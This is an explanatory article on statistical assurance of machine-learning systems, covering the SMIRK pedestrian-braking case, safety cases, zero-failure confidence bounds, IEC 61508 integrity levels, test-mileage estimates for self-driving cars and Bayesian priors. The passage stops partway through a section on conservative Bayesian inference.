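# Probabilistic assurance of machine-learning systems: statistical claims, confidence bounds and engineers' doubts

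## What it means to assure a learned system with numbers

Probabilistic assurance is a way of arguing that a machine is safe enough to use, based on one number for how often it fails and another for how well the evidence supports the first. Engineers have long argued this way about hardware that wears out. The approach is harder to defend when the machine contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. When Markus Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, the respondents rated probabilistic methods the least promising of five families of solutions, though they were not asked why.

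### A car that brakes for pedestrians

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to look for pedestrians in images from a car's forward-facing camera. If the car is about to hit someone, it brakes without waiting for the driver. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK and published it in full in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

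A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the car brakes at full power. The second network and the rules form what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. This is a kind of runtime monitor, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs during use and can trigger a safe fallback.

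Such a system can miss a pedestrian or brake for something that is not one ("ghost braking"). Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver cannot counteract a car that brakes hard on its own.

The code came with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, for instance that the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The evidence consists of test results, inspection records and logs of how the team produced its data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as reasons to think that the test images resemble the roads on which the car will drive. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for both argument and evidence for every safety claim, according to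 the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, use "assurance" to mean only the evidence, though they add that the argument must also be credible.

Safety cases take a lot of work. SMIRK is meant to operate only on single-lane rural roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. These stated conditions, called its operational design domain, are close to the easiest imaginable, yet the safety case for its learned component still took 34 documents and data sets.

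### Why inspecting the network is not enough

For conventional safety-critical software, much of the evidence comes from looking inside the program. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and test until they have exercised the whole structure of the code.

Tracing is the first thing to fail, because a trained network consists of layers of neurons that transform long lists of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to "pedestrian". *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the obstacles to certifying networks under existing standards.

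The written specification is also inadequate. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't say what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, or how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. Engineers turn to learning partly because nobody can write such rules down completely. In practice the training examples serve as the specification, and the National Academies note that it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

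The remaining check is structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines full statement coverage as running every statement at least once. The most critical avionics software has to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Cheng and colleagues found that this criterion is either trivial or hopeless to meet for a neural network. If the neurons compute a smooth function such as the arctangent, the network has no branches and a single test satisfies the criterion. If they use the common ReLU function, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, every neuron is a branch, and the number of branch combinations grows exponentially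 with the number of neurons.

Researchers have since proposed substitutes, most of which count how many neurons a test suite activates. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on them. In several of the experiments it covers, measures based on neuron outputs did not track error detection, while a measure of how surprising the inputs are did better. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, in transformer language models, erroneous inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless noise did. The same measures worked reasonably well as gauges of variety, passing one test of diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and another in 30 of 33. High coverage therefore suggests that the tests were varied, but it is poor evidence that few errors remain.

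Mathematical proof would be better than statistical evidence where it is feasible. Cheng and colleagues verified properties of a small highway-driving network with 84 inputs. Verification took 5.4 seconds for a version with 4 × 10 neurons and nearly four hours for one with 4 × 50. By comparison, a single SMIRK camera image has about 361,000 pixels. The National Academies report that proof methods still do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Tests yield counts of failures, and engineers need statistics to support a claim about future use from those counts.

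### The parts of a probabilistic claim

For the braking system, a complete claim could run as follows (the figures are only illustrative):

> With 95% confidence, the probability that this version of the system fails to brake in an encounter with a pedestrian on a collision course is below 1 in 1,000 on rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, given the mix of encounters that occurs there.

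The failure event is the failure to brake, and the unit of exposure is one encounter, which reliability engineers call a demand. The claim also specifies the operating conditions, including the software version, and sets a bound of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) structures a claim for a customer-support chatbot the same way. A given version is acceptable only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%, for a stated population of customers and within a stated period.

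Remove any part and the claim turns into a different one, usually a weaker one.

A bound on the probability of failure is easy to meet if the claim doesn't define which event counts as a failure. A braking system can avoid all false alarms by never braking, or avoid missing any person by braking for everything, including traffic cones.

SMIRK's 7% limit on misses applies to images, and this choice of unit matters. At 70 km/h the car covers 50 metres in about 2.6 seconds, and the camera takes about 25 images in that time. If misses were independent from one image to the next, the network would almost never miss the same person in all 25. But if it consistently fails to detect certain people, missing 7% of images could mean missing 7% of people. Borg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian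 in no more than one image.

Ghost braking can happen at any moment of driving, so a rate per hour or per mile suits it better than a probability per demand. SMIRK's limit is 0.1% false positives per image. At ten images a second, a network running continuously could produce 36 false alarms an hour and still comply. SMIRK avoids this because the radar must first report an object on a collision course. Converting between units always takes extra information of this sort. For example, if a million cars each had one dangerous encounter every two years, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per encounter would mean 500 failures to brake a year.

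The claim must also specify the operating conditions, including how often each situation comes up as well as which roads and weather are permitted, because the failure probability depends on both. Engineers call this distribution of situations the operational profile. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. By simple weighting, a user who brings nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% success, while a user with the reverse mix would see about 59% from the same model.

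Without a bound, an estimated failure rate does not show how much testing supports it. Zero failures in ten test encounters and zero in ten thousand both give an estimate of zero, though nobody would trust them equally. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point with a measured failure rate of 0.003, which alone does not show how sure anyone can be that the true rate exceeds a limit of 0.001. A bound is of little use without a stated confidence, because an assessor can shrink it at will by accepting a larger chance of being wrong.

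### How a fixed program can have a failure probability

After training, engineers can freeze a network, and a frozen network of SMIRK's kind gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. We can still assign it a probability of failure because what happens on the road is random. Nobody knows which pedestrian will step out next, at what angle or in what clothes, or exactly which of those combinations the network gets wrong.

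Write P(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure per demand is then

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

with the sum running over all possible demands. In other words, p is the share of actual use that falls on inputs the system gets wrong. Suppose the network misses every child who is walking away from the car, and nobody else. If such children make up one encounter in 500, p is 0.002. Near a school they might make up one in 50, and p would be 0.02. The network has not changed at all.

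The formula can give a bound even when the details of a fault are unclear. Ray and Thakkar describe a safety monitor whose fault can cause a failure only on input values of 50 or more. In their example, such values make up 0.57% of use, so the failure probability cannot exceed 0.57%, even if the monitor fails on all of them.

This way of thinking met resistance. A pioneer interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that many experts thought software failures were deterministic, caused by human error, and so could not be treated with probability. Proponents replied that the space of inputs is so large that failures can look like a random process. There was also a commercial obstacle, because "contractors said their software did not fail!"

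The number of bugs in a system is therefore a poor measure of its reliability. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao recounts, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. For the same reason, tests designed to find failures do not directly measure how frequent failures are. SMIRK's tests step through a regular grid of pedestrian speeds, angles and distances. This is a sensible way to look for weak spots, but real pedestrians are not evenly distributed across that grid, so the share of tests that SMIRK fails is not its probability of failure on a road.

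### Broken parts and built-in flaws

When a camera stops working because a connector has corroded, that is a random hardware failure. Physical wear causes it at an unpredictable time, and it may happen in one car but not in an identical car on the same route. The missed child is a systematic failure, caused by a flaw in the design or the training. It recurs in every car with the same network whenever the same conditions recur.

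The remedies therefore differ. A second, identical camera protects against the first one failing, but a second copy of the same network makes the same mistake on the same image.

Safety standards have traditionally treated random hardware failures and systematic failures separately. According to the automation company Pilz's *IEC 62061* page, the hourly failure figure in that machinery standard covers dangerous random hardware failures, and avoiding systematic ones is a separate requirement. Learned perception does not fit this division well, because it can cause harm when nothing has broken and the code contains no bug in the usual sense. The car industry has responded with ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from functions that work as built but not well enough. Burton notes that it requires quantitative acceptance criteria, so assessors now use numbers for systematic failures too, although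 engineers still dispute whether a failure rate for software means anything.

### Two readings of "95%"

In the illustrative claim, the 1 in 1,000 probability describes the braking system, while the 95% probability describes the evidence and can mean two different things.

On the frequentist reading, the true failure rate is fixed but unknown, and the sample of test encounters varies. Ray and Thakkar put the requirement as Pr[L ≤ μ ≤ U] ≥ 1 − δ, where μ is the true rate of correct behaviour, L and U are the limits computed from the data, and δ is the permitted chance of error, here 5%. If a great many teams each ran a test campaign on the same car and computed a bound by the same method, at least 95% of those bounds would hold in the long run. No team could tell whether its own bound was among them, and the method does not justify calling any team's bound 95% probable.

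To a Bayesian, probability measures a degree of belief, and an assessor can hold beliefs about a failure rate that is fixed but unknown. The assessor starts with a prior, the belief held before the tests, and updates it on the results to obtain a posterior. "95% confidence" then means that the posterior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is what most people want to know, but it requires a prior, on which two reasonable assessors may differ.

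Some statements make sense only under a Bayesian interpretation of probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from confidence that a program contains no faults. A particular program either has faults or does not, so this confidence is not a frequency, but an assessor can still be 90% sure that it has none. Suppose the program would fail on one demand in 100 if it were faulty. The probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

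### How small the numbers have to be

Targets depend on how much risk people will tolerate. The National Academies describe this as a matter for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to settle together, case by case. The most widely used scale comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level has a range of failure probabilities. The software company itemis lists the levels and their ranges as follows.

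| Level | Failure probability per demand, for functions in rare demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

According to the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, the line between the two columns is one demand a year. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls SIL 4. Cars have their own standard, ISO 26262, but on this scale the illustrative braking claim would fall within the range for SIL 3 or better. A function needs more than the right failure figure to qualify for a level, because higher levels also impose stricter design rules and more rigorous testing.

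In civil aviation, the customary target for a catastrophic failure condition is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a billion hours is roughly 114,000 years. The software standard DO-178C sets objectives for how aircraft makers develop and check their code, and Littlewood and Strigini count 71 of them for the most critical class of software. Aircraft makers do not show by measurement that their software meets the one-in-a-billion target.

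## What testing without failures can prove

Aircraft makers have a good reason not to measure a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because doing so would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. A short calculation gives this figure and also shows which claims a team can support with fairly little testing.

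### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a team stages n encounters between the braking car and a pedestrian, and the car brakes in every one. Assume that the encounters are independent, that they follow the operational profile, and that nobody changes the software along the way. If the failure probability is p, the car passes one encounter with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and all of them with probability

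(1 − p)ⁿ.

The limit in the illustrative claim is p = 1 in 1,000. A car with that failure probability would get through 100 encounters without a failure 90% of the time, so 100 passes are hardly any evidence that a car is within the limit. It would get through 1,000 about 37% of the time and 2,995 just under 5% of the time. A car with a higher failure probability would be even less likely to get through 2,995. If the team sees no failures in 2,995 encounters, it can therefore exclude every failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95% confidence.

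For any confidence c, the condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c.

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For p = 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 30,000 tests and the exact formula gives 29,956.

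The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure probability p after n encounters without a failure. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. It is 26% after ten encounters and 0.03% after ten thousand.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about half as many tests again, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. At 50%, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, it becomes 0.69. The failure rate being claimed has a larger effect, since showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

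The 95% here is the frequentist kind, so it is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

### Allowing for failures

A zero-failure test often rejects systems that are better than claimed. In the test of 29,956 demands for a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, a system with half the claimed failure rate will pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the claimed rate will pass 74% of the time. A system needs a failure rate of about 1/58 of the claimed rate to have a 95% chance of passing.

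A team can plan for some failures instead. With one failure allowed, the test must be long enough that a system with p = 1 in 10,000 would have at most one failure no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

This takes about 47,400 tests, which is 58% more than the clean record needs. In general, if the system fails k times in n tests, the upper bound at confidence c is the value of p that solves

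Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i tests out of n. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, with no normal approximation. Its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, even when failures are few. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure formula.

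The table applies the formula to a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a system twice as good as the claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% |

Longer tests that allow some failures are more likely to pass a good system and no more likely to pass a bad one. But the team has to choose the row before it starts. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400 in the hope of passing on the second row. A system exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage procedure about 7.6% of the time, so the team could no longer claim 95% confidence.

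In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object that the mathematics requires observers to see no failures, and that one failure means starting again. This overstates what the mathematics requires, as the table shows, but they have a point in practice, because a developer who sees a dangerous failure will want to fix it, and after the fix the old record belongs to a different program.

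### Hours and miles

For a rate per hour, such as how often a car brakes for no reason (ghost braking), the corresponding formula uses the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T. To show that ghost braking happens less than once in 100,000 hours, a team needs about 300,000 hours of driving without it.

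If there are k failures, the bound is the λ that solves

Σ e^(−λT) · (λT)ⁱ / i! = 1 − c, summed from i = 0 to k.

At 95% confidence, the upper bounds on λT, the expected number of failures, are 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75 for zero, one, two and three observed failures. Dividing these by T, the hours or miles driven, gives the upper bound on the failure rate λ.

### The trial counts in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508 part 7 has a table showing how many demands or hours without failure each safety integrity level needs. Daniels and Tudor reprint it. The annex offers a statistical route for existing software with a history of use. It is informative, so nobody has to follow it to comply with the standard.

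| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ (reprint: 4.6 × 10⁵) |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

The reprint lists 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence, which must be a misprint. It is fewer than the 3 × 10⁶ hours listed for 95%, and higher confidence can't require less testing. The formula gives 4.6 divided by 10⁻⁶, or 4.6 × 10⁶ hours, which also fits the pattern of the rows below.

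Each of the other entries is 3 or 4.6 divided by the strict end of the level's range. For SIL 3, the annex requires enough tests to show a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. The illustrative braking claim only requires a probability below 1 in 1,000, so 2,995 encounters support it, a tenth of the number the annex requires for SIL 3.

The two halves of the table differ enormously in how feasible the testing is. A test rig might get through 300,000 demands in a few weeks, but three billion hours is 342,000 years.

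### Waiting for one failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the customary aviation target. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a team testing a single unit should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten.

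These figures are waiting times for one failure in a system that just meets its target. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes three times as long with no failures, or 342 years on 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli also get 342 years, but from a test that runs until the third failure. Their test would reject a good system 5% of the time and accept a system ten times worse about 1% of the time.

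Such a target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years of service. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a limit of 10% for each is not overly strict. But in those 30 years the whole fleet would fly only about 100 million hours, one thirtieth of the three billion failure-free hours that would support the claim.

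Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the successive failures of a program under repair and extrapolate to its present reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. A system that reads ten inputs a second needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour target. If the trend held, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

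Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing exposes frequent faults first, so each later fix removes a rarer one.

Redundancy doesn't help much either. If two separately written programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, they would hardly ever fail together, provided their failures were independent. But to show independence, a team must look for joint failures. Butler and Finelli calculate that if these occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would take over 1,000 years of testing to have a reasonable chance of seeing one. Experiments with less reliable programs give little reason to expect independence, because different teams' versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

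### Slow systems that can be tested quickly

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Let K be the number of inputs a system receives per hour of use, t the length of the mission in hours, and P the permitted probability of failure per mission. If each test takes time R, the expected time to the first failure is about

R · K · t / P.

The product K · t is the number of inputs in a mission. A system that receives few inputs can meet the same target with a higher failure probability on each, and testing takes less time if the inputs can be run faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli set R at a tenth of a second and kept the target failure probability of one in a billion for ten hours.

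| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not think this would help many systems. Flight controls need ten inputs a second or more, and nobody can lower that rate. Systems that need inputs less often usually do more work on each one, so R grows too. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

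An emergency brake is a better candidate for this kind of testing than a flight control system, because it acts only when a collision is near. If a simulator needs four seconds for an encounter, 29,956 encounters take about 33 hours. If none of them ended in failure, a team could support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 simulated encounters after a weekend of testing. The claim would extend to real encounters only if the simulated pedestrians were a fair sample of real ones.

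Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought that cheap computing had changed the problem. Engineers can now simulate very long test campaigns, so the number of tests is less often the weak point, and more of the doubt concerns the test equipment and the procedure that judges the outputs. They also complained that others kept citing them as saying that no one can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had set no such limit, and what is feasible depends on the system and the budget.

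### What a clean record says about the next one

An operator is likely to ask how long the system will keep working, which cannot be read directly from a bound on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this question with a Bayesian calculation in their 1993 paper.

They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ and an observer who starts out ignorant, treating all values of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀ · e^(−λt₀). For a known λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the observer's belief gives

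P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should give the system even odds of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving the next 10,000. To be 95% sure of a failure-free period, the observer must first have seen the system run without failure for 19 times as long.

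The result depends on the starting belief, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that this one is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. So they considered a system that must have a median time to failure of a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and asked what an observer must have believed before the test to conclude that it meets the requirement. In their example, the observer had to start with a 46% belief that the system would survive a million hours, and the test raised this only to the required 50%.

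Frequentist bounds give similar results. Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to agree within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs, which would themselves need evidence.

### How many miles without a death

Human drivers are a natural benchmark for road vehicles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they match it. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

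The simplest case is the zero-failure formula with one mile as the unit. It gives 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add earlier evidence and get 69 million or 476 million miles, depending on how strongly that evidence supports the car.

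| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

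The second row needs about 96 failures, however long they take to occur. For deaths, this would mean 96 people killed in the course of the test. The third row comes from

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, small improvements are very hard to demonstrate. A fleet that was 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles to show it on deaths.

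Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. More encouragingly, their figures imply that if a fleet were much safer, developers would need far fewer miles to prove it.

### What the driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has the largest record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its published safety data. Three months earlier, the total was about 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The fleet drove about 50 million miles in that quarter, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would drive in a year.

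The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had about 183 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. With a 95% Poisson bound, the reduction is still at least 80%. The human figure includes an upward correction for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be around three quarters.

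Crashes with a serious injury or a death are rarer. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them, or 55 fewer than expected, which implies about three crashes against an expected 58. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.75, so even this small count supports a reduction of at least 86%, if one takes the human benchmark as known.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a difference in the same direction. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while human drivers report few of theirs. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents, including some with other companies' cars, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless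 miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. This was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different periods. Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. With counts of this size, the choice of benchmark probably matters more than the sampling error that a confidence bound measures.

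This evidence covers surface streets in a few cities with little snow, and it combines different software versions. It also became available only after the cars had gone into service. Waymo itself uses the mileage as a retrospective check and decides whether a new version is ready by other means, which it describes in a safety case.

The record is still too short to support claims about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but at the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would also have a 58% chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

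The published figures allow a rough calculation. They count fatal crashes under serious injury or worse, so at most about three can have been fatal. If none were, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, slightly above the human figure. The bound rises to 1.75 if one was fatal and to 2.86 if all three were. Even with no fatal crashes, the fleet's mileage up to June 2026 would therefore have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At its current pace the fleet passed that distance in early July, but this shows with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human figure only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars.

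The national figure is also a crude benchmark here. It counts deaths, while the bound applies to crashes, and it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much by location, and a different local rate would change the mileage needed.

Suppose, though, that the national rate is about right and that the fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is 80% lower, in line with its record on injuries. A test that allowed one fatal crash would need 435 million miles, and the fleet would have a 75% chance of passing. A test that allowed two would need 578 million miles, and the fleet's chance of passing would rise to 87%. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027.

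## Adding earlier evidence with Bayesian inference

The test counts so far do not depend on what a team knew before testing began. A braking system that engineers have verified and simulated for three years needs the same 29,956 clean encounters to support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 as one that nobody has examined. With Bayesian inference, engineers can include the earlier evidence through the prior. But when the data contain few or no failures, the choice of prior can change the amount of testing needed by a factor of several.

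### Updating a Beta prior

The textbook way to describe belief about a failure probability p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

The mean of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β is α / (α + β). Statisticians like to use it as a prior because it is simple to update. If the system fails k times in n independent tests, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), and the result is another Beta distribution with parameters α + k and β + n − k. A Beta prior therefore works like a record of imaginary earlier tests.

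Setting α = β = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally likely. After n passes, the probability that p is at most b is then 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1), so a claim requires one fewer pass than under the frequentist formula. With other priors, the number of passes required for a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 95% is quite different.

| Prior | α | β | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 29,955 |
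| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 19,200 |
| Uniform, plus 9,999 imaginary passes | 1 | 10,000 | 19,956 |
| Uniform, plus one imaginary failure | 2 | 1 | about 47,400 |

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for someone with no particular information, and Zhao and colleagues note that regulatory guidance suggests it. Yet it requires a third fewer tests than the uniform prior. Safety engineers usually have test results with no failures, and the two priors then give different estimates. After 30,000 passes without a failure, the mean failure probability is 1 in 30,002 under the uniform prior and 1 in 60,002 under the Jeffreys prior. With 50 failures in 500,000 tests, the two would nearly agree, at 1 in 9,804 and 1 in 9,901.

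A Beta prior also assigns a probability to every possible range of p, which is far more detail than any assessor knows. Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured the effect of this extra detail in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Under the full uniform prior, 4,602 passes justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will also succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, and looked for the least favourable prior consistent with them. With that prior, the same claim needed between 39,000 and 47,000 passes, depending on where they divided the ranges. Most of the strength of the original conclusion therefore came from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which was chosen for convenience.

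### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states a goal ε that the developers were trying to reach and a probability θ that the system's failure probability is at most ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after taking the test results into account, and reports that confidence.

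Suppose the claim is that p is at most b, where b is larger than ε, and the system has passed n independent tests. A system with failure probability p passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim is

A / (A + B),

where A adds up (1 − p)ⁿ, weighted by the prior, over all values of p up to b, and B does the same for values above b. The worst prior makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible.

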